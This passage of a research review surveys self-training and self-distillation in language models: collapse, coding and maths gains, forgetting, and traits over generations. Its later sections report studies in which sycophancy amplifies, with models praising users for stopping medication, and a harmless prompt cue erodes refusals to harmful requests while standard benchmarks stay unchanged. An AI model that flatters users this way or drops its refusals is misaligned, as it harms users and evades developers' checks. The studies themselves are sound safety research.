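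*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller loss when models kept training on general text. The study used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, a model generated a billion tokens and then continued training on them. When the models wrote without a prompt, their average scores on six benchmarks changed as follows.

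| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |

The smaller model's score fell most on Natural Questions, which asks for facts without offering options. It dropped from 29.0 to 26.0 there, but only from 59.8 to 59.4 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. We would expect this if models lose rare facts first, but the larger model's score fell most on DROP, a test of reasoning about a given text.

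The training procedure itself doesn't seem to cause the decline. When Nakamura and colleagues trained on a billion tokens from another curated corpus instead, the smaller model's average rose to 60.6 and the larger one's stayed at 65.3. Selecting generated texts by how predictable they were to the model did not raise the average above its starting level. The texts' measured variety had no consistent link to the scores, so lost variety may not be the main cause of this early decline. The researchers call the result model collapse, a term that suggests useless models, but the scores fell by less than two points over three rounds. They attribute successful self-improvement to the human-designed steps around it, which bring in outside information.

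### Keeping real data in the mix

Many studies of model collapse discard the old data in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the real data and adding each round's synthetic data to it. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories, starting from new random weights in each round. Loss on held-out stories rose from round to round when synthetic data replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

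They explain the difference using linear regression. Every teacher adds fresh noise to its labels, unlike the teachers in the earlier regression results, who passed on exact predictions. If each student sees only the latest labels, the noise from all the rounds adds up, and the squared error of the $n$th model is $n$ times that of the first. If the data accumulate, round $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of the training set when its data arrive, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to $1/i^2$:

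$$\frac{\text{error of model } n}{\text{error of model } 1} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

Accumulation also makes the training set larger. To check whether size alone explains the benefit, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a purely synthetic dataset that grows at the same rate. The error of models trained on it still grows without limit, but only logarithmically. The table shows the error relative to the first model's.

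| Model | Latest synthetic data, fixed amount | Latest synthetic data, growing amount | Real data plus all synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

Keeping the old data limits new errors but does not remove the old ones. In the formula, noise in the original real labels keeps its full weight of 1 in every later model, because the synthetic data repeat what the first model learned from that noise. A systematic fault in those labels would persist in the same way.

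A model can lose rare content even when its error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues accumulated data for a model that generates pictures of faces, its test error still rose, though much more slowly than when they replaced the data. The faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone, because synthetic data make up so much of the mix. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stability depends on keeping the share of real data high enough.

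Preventing collapse doesn't necessarily prevent a bias from growing. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang (2025) repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own text and found that its continuations of political sentences leaned increasingly to the right. Accumulating data or preserving some of the original data reduced collapse, but the lean kept growing. Wang also found that collapse and the political bias were associated with different sets of neurons, which suggests that they have different causes.

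## Evidence on knowledge and reasoning in language models

In the long chains described in the previous section, models mostly trained on general text, and many slowly got worse. Developers who deliberately use self-distillation usually have a narrower aim, such as getting a model to write better programs or learn new facts without forgetting old ones. They train for one round or a few hundred steps, and most give the model some outside information during training. Several studies report large gains, but others found that some of these gains disappear on new problems.

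### Fewer slips in programs

Zhang and colleagues used the least outside help, training each model on its own unchecked programs. All six models they tested improved on LiveCodeBench v6, by between 2.1 and 12.9 percentage points, even though the training problems came from a different collection. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained the most. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in five attempts rose from 53.5% to 71.6%, a larger increase than for a single attempt. Sharpening alone would be unlikely to do that, because it makes the five attempts more alike.

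Their explanation distinguishes two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as just after "if n ==", only one token is right. The model usually ranks that token first but spreads a little probability over many unlikely ones. At a "fork", such as the first line of a function, several tokens could each begin a good solution. Lowering the temperature reduces errors at locks but also reduces variety at forks, and raising it does the opposite. Training on truncated samples teaches the model to drop the unlikely tokens at locks while keeping several options at forks, so it can then run at a higher temperature without making more errors. When only its temperature was changed, the original model scored at most 43.5%, compared with 55.3% after training.

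Small error rates add up over a long program. If a program has 500 locks and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it gets all of them right only 61% of the time. At 99.99% per lock, this rises to 95%.

These slips appear in some samples and not others, which is why the method can remove them. If the model has learned the wrong name for a function, its most likely token at that lock is wrong, and truncation may discard the right one. The student would then make the mistake more consistently. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but even after training, Qwen3-30B-Instruct failed all five attempts on about 46% of the hard problems.

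### New facts without losing old ones

Fine-tuning a model on new facts often makes it forget facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it reliably answered correctly and 8,000 it never answered correctly. They then tested it on other facts it had reliably known. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they left the new facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

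Their remedy uses self-distillation to limit how far the model's outputs change. They trained the model on known facts for one pass through the data and froze a copy as the teacher. Then they trained on all the facts with the usual loss plus a KL penalty for moving away from the teacher's probabilities. The fall in accuracy shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Restricting the weights instead of the outputs worked much less well, leaving accuracy on the old facts at 78–84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

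Forgetting seems to come from interference between similar names. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. But it could learn a million facts about random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42", and forget almost nothing. Self-distillation kept the model's internal representations of the old names from drifting.

Self-distillation also helped with ordinary instruction data. Accuracy on known facts was 82.0% before training, 79.5% after standard fine-tuning, and 85.2% with self-distillation. The self-distilled model followed instructions slightly better too.

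The training labels supplied the right answers for the 8,000 facts that the model had got wrong, and the penalty hardly interfered with learning them. But the penalty protects a false belief as much as a true one if no label contradicts it. Kaplan and colleagues measured only facts that the model had known, so we can't tell from their results how many false beliefs the penalty preserved.

Training a model on its own answers can also protect its skills. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the solutions included in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5% to 83.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on answers sampled from the model itself raised accuracy to 94.6%. The paper's explanation is that the model's own answers disturb its style of reasoning less.

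Self-distillation also helps in pretraining, where a model that sees the same text many times starts to memorise it. *Self-Distillation for Data-Scarce Language Model Pretraining* compared two model sizes at eight levels of data scarcity. Self-distillation beat direct training, weight decay and averaging the weights over time whenever there was less text than prescribed by the Chinchilla rule, a common guide to how much data a model of a given size needs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also found that self-distillation can beat the best ordinary regularisation. These results fit the regression theory, in which refitting removes noise, but we shouldn't expect refitting to remove a myth that recurs throughout the text.

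### Teachers that have seen the answer

Training can correct a misconception only if it supplies information that the model lacks. Context-conditioned self-distillation can supply this information through the teacher's prompt. Researchers usually compare this method with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a question, scores each one, and makes the better ones more likely. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, whereas a self-teacher whose prompt includes the solution assigns credit to each token separately.

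In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) call their version SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization). The teacher's prompt contains either feedback, such as an error message, or another attempt by the same model that passed the tests. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote code to list the numbers from 1 to n and was told "Don't include n." When the model reread its code with this feedback, it gave lower probabilities mainly to the tokens that needed to change.

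On LiveCodeBench v6, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the samples. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, and SDPO's answers were up to eleven times shorter. SDPO also worked on individual problems that the model almost never solved, where 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of containing a correct program. Majority voting could not have helped on these problems, but training on the feedback from failed attempts found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

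In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) put a reference solution in the teacher's prompt, a method they called on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). The table shows average accuracy in percent on three mathematics competitions.

| Model | Start | Fine-tuned on solutions | GRPO, best checkpoint | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
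| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

OPSD also used far less compute, since it needed one sample of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. But choosing the best checkpoint by its test scores inflates the results of both methods. At step 100, OPSD had gained 5.4 points with the smallest model and only 0.2 and 1.6 with the larger ones.

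Zhao and colleagues found that teacher and student differed more on stylistic words, such as connectives, than on mathematical tokens. They had to cap the loss on each token to keep style from dominating training.

### Learning not to doubt

Giving the teacher the solution changes how often it expresses doubt. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 mathematics problems that were hard for it. They varied the help in the prompt and counted how many times the model used ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

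| Help in the prompt | Average score | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A student that imitates guided answers, which are written with the full solution in view, learns to write as if it had seen the solution too. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct guided answers, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they used 800 correct answers written without help instead, it fell only to 51.0%. The guided answers were also one-sixth as long and left out most of the working, so the lack of words expressing doubt isn't the only possible cause of the larger drop.

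SDPO with the full solution in the teacher's prompt reduced the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Removing the reasoning from the solution made the fall smaller. To test the effect of doubt words separately, the researchers ran GRPO with a penalty for using them, even in correct answers. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though by less than with SDPO, so suppressing doubt seems to cause some of the harm.

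Training can entrench a misconception by removing a model's habit of checking its work. Suppose a model starts a certain kind of problem with a false assumption 40% of the time. In half of those cases it later writes something like "wait, let me check" and recovers, so it is wrong 20% of the time. If training removes the checking and changes nothing else, the model will make the false assumption just as often but be wrong 40% of the time, even though it still has the knowledge it needs to notice the mistake.

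The effect can also compound. Kim and colleagues got the best results when they froze the teacher at the initial weights. When they slowly updated the teacher toward the student instead, answers shortened more and accuracy fell further. They suggest that as the student becomes more confident, so does the teacher, which then makes the student even more confident.

Less doubt does not always hurt performance. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on at most 128 mathematics problems, the model quickly reached high scores on them with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, SDPO fell behind GRPO. On competition problems outside the training set, SDPO left the model below its starting level even with the largest training set, and the loss was worse with smaller ones. This may be because the model can skip checking its work on problems it has practised but needs to check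 it on unfamiliar ones.

### Trained problems and new ones

Kim and colleagues also noticed that SDPO's success on LiveCodeBench came from training and testing on the same 131 problems. Training used only some of each problem's tests, and the evaluation used all of them. Adhinarta and colleagues therefore split the problems themselves in half, trained on one half for 200 steps, and tested on both. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over four seeds.

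| Model | SDPO, trained problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

With SDPO, the models learned to solve the training problems, usually with programs that also passed unseen tests, but what they learned did not carry over to other problems. The original comparison also stopped after about 80 steps, when SDPO was still ahead of GRPO on the training problems. With both Qwen models, GRPO overtook SDPO on those problems after about 160 steps.

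The same researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on all five. Each row below gives accuracy in percent after 200 steps, with the trained subject in bold. The last column is the average change on the other four subjects.

| Training | Biology | Chemistry | Materials | Physics | Tool use | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 41.3 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 57.9 | |
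| SDPO on biology | **52.5** | 36.7 | 32.6 | 37.8 | 58.9 | −12.8 |
| SDPO on chemistry | 27.1 | **77.7** | 36.0 | 46.6 | 30.6 | −16.6 |
| SDPO on materials | 33.0 | 47.0 | **73.5** | 45.3 | 35.1 | −7.1 |
| SDPO on physics | 33.7 | 45.2 | 47.2 | **73.1** | 12.5 | −12.5 |
| SDPO on tool use | 38.1 | 46.9 | 56.6 | 51.7 | **53.5** | +0.9 |
| GRPO on biology | **51.0** | 42.1 | 60.5 | 59.9 | 59.6 | +1.2 |
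| GRPO on chemistry | 31.1 | **68.9** | 62.3 | 60.3 | 59.1 | +1.6 |
| GRPO on materials | 26.9 | 46.1 | **76.2** | 61.7 | 59.1 | +1.2 |
| GRPO on physics | 27.0 | 43.6 | 63.2 | **72.4** | 58.4 | +0.9 |
| GRPO on tool use | 30.4 | 41.9 | 54.3 | 54.8 | **66.3** | −2.1 |

On new questions similar to the training ones, SDPO and GRPO did about equally well on average in the trained subjects (66.1% and 67.0%). But training with SDPO on any of the four sciences damaged the model's existing abilities in other areas. The damage to tool use varied a lot between seeds, but the drops in materials science and physics were large and consistent.

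Adhinarta and colleagues also calculated which small change to the weights would most increase the reward on new programming problems, and measured its cosine similarity to each method's first updates. A value of 1 means the same direction, and a negative value means that a small step along the update would lower the reward. For Qwen3-8B, the similarity was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. For the other two models, SDPO's similarity was close to zero, and it was lower than GRPO's for all three.

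### Does the solution teach anything?

If OPSD works by passing on what the solution contains, replacing the solution with an irrelevant one should remove the gain. Adhinarta and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, which can answer directly or after long "thinking". Zhao and colleagues had used a thinking teacher and a student that answered directly, so the teacher had both the solution and the thinking as advantages. The table separates the two. It shows average accuracy in percent on the mathematics competitions, both when the student thinks during the test and when it answers directly.

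| Teacher | Solution in the teacher's prompt | Student thinks | Student answers directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| Thinks | For the same problem | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| Thinks | None | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| Thinks | For a different problem | 65.1 | 33.2 |
| Answers directly | For the same problem | 64.6 | 19.5 |
| Answers directly | None | 64.5 | 20.4 |
| Answers directly | For a different problem | 64.9 | 19.1 |

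The right solution never clearly helped more than the alternatives, and the teacher's token probabilities on a sample answer were very similar with and without that solution. The large gains in the last column came from the thinking teacher. Its students started to think aloud even in direct mode, and often wrote a stray end-of-thinking marker. So OPSD seems to have spread a way of reasoning that the model already had, instead of correcting its beliefs.

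Li, Xue and colleagues at Peking University reached a similar conclusion in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), where they also tested wrong answers in the teacher's prompt. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% when the teacher's prompt contained the correct final answers. With wrong answers, it rose to 42.2% or 40.8%, depending on how the researchers made them wrong. A stronger model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, fell from 63.5% to between 57% and 59% with either kind. Because wrong answers raised Qwen's score at least as much as correct ones, the gain can't come from the answer being correct.

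Li and colleagues found that OPSD worked only under narrow conditions. When teacher and student both used the thinking mode, average accuracy for three Qwen3 models fell from 53.5% to 50.7%. Across five models, OPSD with solutions gained an average of 0.9 points when the students' training answers were limited to 256 tokens, but lost 1.0 when the limit was 1,024. Longer training usually made results worse. OPSD failed most severely on a Qwen3-4B base model that they had first fine-tuned on worked solutions, reducing its accuracy from 34.7% to 2.0% and the share of its answers in the required format from 89% to 3%.

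OPSD takes so little compute that it can still be worth trying on a small model. With Qwen3-1.7B, it reached 38.0% in less than one GPU-hour, while GRPO reached 37.1% in 114 GPU-hours. But OPSD left the 4B and 8B models less accurate in mathematics than when they started. Most of these runs used a single seed, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

A self-teacher's signal may be most useful when the student is wrong. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) had two small Qwen3 models continue their partial answers many times to estimate how often each next token led to a correct result. They then measured how closely the teacher's signal matched a push towards the tokens that led to success. The average cosine similarity was 0.03 to 0.06 on wrong attempts and about 0.01 or less on correct ones. Even the higher figures are small because many of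 the disagreements between teacher and student are about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4".

They also point out a limit that matters for misconceptions. With reverse KL, which SDPO uses in its basic form, the push on the score of token $j$ is

$$p_j\,(\bar\ell - \ell_j), \qquad \ell_j = \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

where $p_j$ is the student's probability, $q_j$ is the teacher's, and $\bar\ell$ is the student's average of $\ell$. The factor $p_j$ makes the push small for any token the student considers unlikely. Suppose the student gives the right token a probability of 0.1% and a wrong one 99.9%, while the teacher gives each 50%. The push towards the right token is then only about 0.007. With forward KL, it would be $q_j - p_j$, or 0.499, which is about seventy times larger. The choice of loss can therefore decide whether a teacher that knows better corrects a firm misconception quickly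 or barely affects it.

The critics have tested a few versions of these methods on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and larger models might make better use of a solution. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage grew with model size. In the split test, both Qwen models' scores on new problems fell, though the larger model's fell less. Until someone finds a clear gain on new problems, SDPO's published coding scores are better evidence that a model can learn the answers to particular problems than that it has lost the misconceptions behind its errors. Zhang and colleagues' gain is more convincing as a general improvement, though mainly in avoiding slips.

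### Confidence in wrong answers

Kim and colleagues warn that suppressing doubt may lead models to give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence. They inferred this rather than measuring it, since their experiments counted doubt words and correct answers. A model could stop writing "maybe" and still assign accurate probabilities to its answers.

Researchers who measure a model's confidence directly usually test whether it is calibrated, meaning that the model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. *Know When You're Wrong* reports an average calibration error of 0.034 (zero is perfect) for a model fine-tuned on self-distilled answers. When the model was trained with reinforcement learning instead, the error was 0.135, only slightly lower than before training. So training a model on its own answers doesn't have to make it overconfident. But the fine-tuning was designed to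 make confidence match correctness, and the teacher did not have a solution to copy from.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) studies the more worrying case, in which the teacher has information that the student lacks. The model ends each answer with its confidence, such as "Confidence: 0.85", and the student is trained on this statement along with the rest of the answer. High confidence in a correct answer is justified for a teacher with the solution in its prompt. If the student learns to state the same confidence without the solution, its stated confidence will be higher than its own evidence justifies.

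Calibration averages over many questions, so it can't show whether a particular misconception has become more common. Accuracy can't show this either, because a fall from 54.8% to 20.2% could mean that the model now makes many different mistakes or that it makes the same ones more often. Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO left Qwen3-14B with fewer distinct programs per training problem than GRPO did, but they did not check whether its wrong programs had become more alike. Researchers could test whether self-distillation reinforces misconceptions by asking the same questions many times before and after it and recording how often the model gives its most common wrong answer. None of the critiques of SDPO and OPSD described here reports that figure.

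## Evidence on traits and values over several generations

Studies of traits come closer than accuracy tests to showing whether a particular error becomes more common. Researchers measure a single tendency, such as flattery or willingness to help with harmful requests, repeatedly during training. Their results seem to conflict. In one large set of experiments, most traits stayed level or faded, but in another, models that initially refused most harmful requests ended up answering nearly all of them.

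### Implanted traits mostly persist or fade

Roe and colleagues gave each model one of seven traits and tracked that trait through repeated fine-tuning. The traits were hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), pessimism about NVIDIA shares, and "misalignment", which they taught with examples of reckless financial advice.

To implant a trait, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that showed it. This "seed model" then answered everyday questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and its answers became the training data for the next round. In the main experiments, each round trained a fresh copy of the initial model, which had never had the trait.

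GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to twelve test questions per trait from 1 to 100, once for the strength of the trait and once for coherence. A run counted as amplification if the trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in any round from the fourth on. This rule is fairly generous because a temporary rise is enough, but a trait that starts above 85 can't qualify.

When models trained on chat answers, amplification was rare and depended on tiny differences in the data. Superstitious optimism grew in Qwen3-4B when the seed set had 24 examples and each later round used 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, the trait fell almost to zero by the sixth round. More data made traits steadier but did not strengthen them. The bliss score stayed roughly level with 250 or 1,000 answers per round, and one series kept the trait for twenty rounds.

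Roe and colleagues also trained models on whole documents instead of chat answers, which is closer to pretraining on web text. They tested three of the traits on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait. In Qwen3-32B, the misalignment and bliss traits grew when each round used 30 documents but stayed level or faded when each round used 50.

Chance may explain some of this. With 30 samples, luck has a large effect on how strongly the trait appears in the next training set, whereas with 1,000 it has very little. Chance would weaken the trait in some runs as well as strengthen it in others, and many runs did lose it.

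The researchers repeated the amplified chat runs with new random seeds to see whether the traits would grow again. The trait grew in 43 of 170 repeats that kept the original seed model, but in only 1 of 170 that retrained the seed model too. Many of the retrained seed models had barely acquired the trait, so they had little to amplify. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples was enough to take the trait from barely present to a score above 40. With the original seed model, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 repeats, sycophancy in 5 of 40 and superstitious optimism in none of 20. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the growth of hopelessness from that seed model.

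### Preference training with and without fresh starts

Traits grew much more reliably when Roe and colleagues used DPO to favour the latest model's answers over the initial model's. When each round started from the previous round's weights, superstitious optimism and bliss kept rising and in some runs reached the top of the scale. Misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment hardly at all. Superstitious optimism also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds earlier instead of the initial one.

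Restarting from the initial weights in every round mostly stopped the trait from growing. The exception was a setup with a large set of answer pairs and a learning rate that stayed constant instead of falling during the round, but the trait stopped growing after the second round.

The DPO loss suggests why fresh starts help. Suppose each round continued until the loss could fall no further. The new model would then be

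$$p_j(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{start}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{j-1}(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the initial model, $p_{j-1}$ is the latest one, $p_{\text{start}}$ is the model from which the round starts, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from that starting point. Suppose the initial model gives a pessimistic answer to some question 20% of the time and the latest model does so 30% of the time. With $\beta = 0.4$, the highest value in the experiments, the next model would do so 49% of the time after a fresh start and 62% after continual training. The trait would grow either way.

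The actual rounds stopped far short of this ideal, because each was a single pass over 40 to 160 pairs at a low learning rate. Such a round can change the model only a little, and continual training accumulates these changes while a fresh start discards them. If this is right, fresh starts protect against amplification partly because the rounds are short. The exception with more pairs fits this explanation, but the evidence is thin. When Roe and colleagues raised the learning rate in the fresh-start version, the models mostly became incoherent instead of showing more of the trait.

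Carrying weights over from one generation to the next isn't enough to amplify a trait. Roe and colleagues continually trained Qwen3-4B on its own documents and found no clear case of amplification. Training a model to imitate its own recent text changes it little because it already writes similar text. Preference training instead pushes the model in a direction, and the model can keep moving that way after it has gone further than the answers it learned from.

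Liu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tried to remove political leanings they had trained into Llama-3.1-8B. They started with eleven versions of the model, whose answers ranged from always matching the Republican majority to almost always matching the Democratic one. A second round of ordinary fine-tuning could make any of them neutral, using data in which each side supplied 40% to 60% of the answers. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they started, probably because the effects of pairs favouring opposite sides cancel out. Making a strongly partisan model neutral with DPO required a clear majority of answers from the other side. Developers may therefore need more than balanced preference data to remove an unwanted trait that preference training has built up.

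### Stronger traits often made worse text

When a trait did grow, the model's writing usually got worse. The most superstitiously optimistic chat model reached nearly the maximum trait score with answers that were mostly lucky emojis. Llama-3.3-70B, trained repeatedly on hopeless answers, began apologizing in loops. Roe and colleagues regard this decline as a natural safeguard, since a developer would be unlikely to release a model that writes like that.

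The safeguard was weaker in continual preference training. Coherence scores mostly stayed high while the trait grew, although sentences were much shorter by the fourth round. The models' responses also became less predictable at first, so the trait did not grow simply because the models kept repeating one response.

Sycophantic chat models could also remain fluent. In the runs where sycophancy grew, they praised users for stopping their medication, maxing out their credit cards, or choosing essential oils over surgery. Their praise followed repetitive templates but was readable. Users may also reward sycophancy, so the safeguard may be least reliable where the pressure toward a trait is greatest.

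### A harmless cue that wears away refusals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied refusals under context-conditioned self-distillation. They trained Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B on twenty harmful requests, all of which the models initially refused or answered safely. The teacher's prompt contained a short cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Each updated student became the next teacher.

The researchers then tested the models on two sets of harmful requests not used in training. SORRY-Bench measures how often a model complies with 440 requests, and StrongREJECT scores how harmful its answers are to 313 requests. With "Excellent" as the cue and the teacher writing the answers (the off-policy form), compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. With "I like Owls" as the cue, Phi-4's compliance reached 89%. The effect was smaller in the on-policy form,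 but Qwen3's compliance still reached 73% with "I like Owls".

A control cue, "Do not help with my request", lowered harmful behaviour or left it about the same. Whether the self-training loop removes refusals therefore depends on the cue.

These figures show the models near their worst because, for each version, the researchers chose the stage of training with the highest misalignment on a separate set of questions. They excluded models that gave broken answers more than 5% of the time. If training continued long enough, the models produced nonsense or echoed the cue. Before that point, their scores in school mathematics and instruction-following did not fall, so a developer who checked only these abilities would have missed the misalignment. Misalignment could also appear before the writing deteriorated. In Roe and colleagues' chat and document experiments, the writing usually deteriorated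 first.

The effect was weaker but still present when a simulated user replaced the fixed cue. Qwen3 8B played the user, as either an enthusiastic learner or a practical person, and was told to accept refusals. Compliance rose from 31% to as much as 64% in the off-policy form and 55% in the on-policy form. In the on-policy form, the user had to praise whatever the model wrote, so it also praised harmful answers once the model began giving them. Such praise can't explain the off-policy result, because there the user only stated a preference for clear or useful explanations before the model answered.

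Training on randomly generated harmless requests alone did not cause misalignment. However, the researchers found particular harmless requests that did, and off-policy training on those raised SORRY-Bench compliance to 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. StrongREJECT scores were only 24% and 21%, which suggests that many of the answers gave little harmful help. Mixing random harmless requests with harmful ones did not reliably prevent misalignment. When three quarters of the training requests were harmless, off-policy compliance still reached 72% and 90%, although on-policy compliance for Qwen3 fell to 14%.

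The increase was greater in larger models. Across six Qwen3 models, compliance fell slightly in the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion). Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts, so the cue moves the teacher further from the student. The smaller models also complied more often before training, which left less room for an increase.

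### Why the moving teacher matters

The models' probabilities changed most for the first few tokens of a response. Earlier research had found that safety training mainly affects how a response begins, so a small change there may be enough to turn a refusal into an answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that the cue slightly shifts these first tokens and that repeated self-distillation then amplifies the shift.

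Two further tests support the role of repetition. When the researchers froze the teacher at its original weights, compliance did not rise. Nor did it rise when they simply fine-tuned the model on the original teacher's safe answers. With a frozen teacher, the student has nothing more to learn once

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x, f)$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $f$ for the cue. With a moving teacher, the student stops only when

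$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = p_\theta(y \mid x, f)$$

so training continues for as long as the cue makes any difference to the current model.

Suppose a cue multiplies the odds of an unusual opening by 1.5, and the model initially uses that opening 1% of the time. A student that fully matches a frozen teacher will use it 1.5% of the time. If each student becomes the next teacher and the cue keeps the same effect, the rate reaches 37% after ten rounds and 82% after fifteen.

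This explains how a small effect can grow, but not why it grows towards compliance. When the researchers put the harmless cues into the original models' prompts, the models complied about as often as before, or less. The cue may first make the models replace their standard refusals with less common ones, which training has associated less strongly with refusing. The models might then begin to comply only after several updates. Nobody has tested this, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues present even their explanation based on first tokens as a hypothesis.

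### Gender and politics in self-generated text

Social biases can also grow when a model is trained on its own text without any added cue. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions, then on biographies the model had written itself. The model wrote these either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real biography or by following three real examples in its prompt.

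To measure bias, the researchers asked each model to choose between a person's actual profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each of 28 professions, they compared the model's accuracy on men's and women's biographies. The gap is the root mean square of the 28 differences, in percentage points. The table starts with the model trained once on human text.

| Training text | Start of each round | Before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
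|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations of real openings | Latest weights | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continuations of real openings | Fresh start | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Written from three examples | Latest weights | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Written from three examples | Fresh start | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human text again | Latest weights | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | |

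The gap grew in all four versions that used self-generated text but not when the model kept training on human text, so the generated text seems to be responsible rather than the extra training. Existing stereotypes became stronger in some professions. In the first row's version, the model recognised female nurses 9 percentage points more often than male nurses before training on its own text, and 43 points more often after five rounds.

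Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fresh starts partly reduce the problem, but their table supports this only weakly. For continuations of real openings, the largest gap was smaller with fresh starts than without (18.3 against 20.4), but for biographies written from examples it was larger (19.7 against 18.8). The results for individual professions were also erratic. With fresh starts and real openings, the difference for nurses went from 8 points in the third round to 49 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth.

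The fall in the third row also doesn't necessarily mean that the model became fairer. By the fifth round, it answered only 24.6% of MMLU questions correctly, no better than guessing among the four options. A failing model may have a smaller gap because it can no longer use the information in a biography, including the clues its stereotypes depend on.

Wang found that GPT-2's political lean grew more strongly and consistently. Before any fine-tuning, a classifier labelled 46.8% of the articles it generated as right-leaning, 47.9% as centrist and about 5% as left-leaning. After fine-tuning on 1,518 real articles split equally between left, right and centre, the right-leaning share was 53.7%. It then rose as the models trained on generated articles, reaching 67.6% in the sixth round before levelling off.

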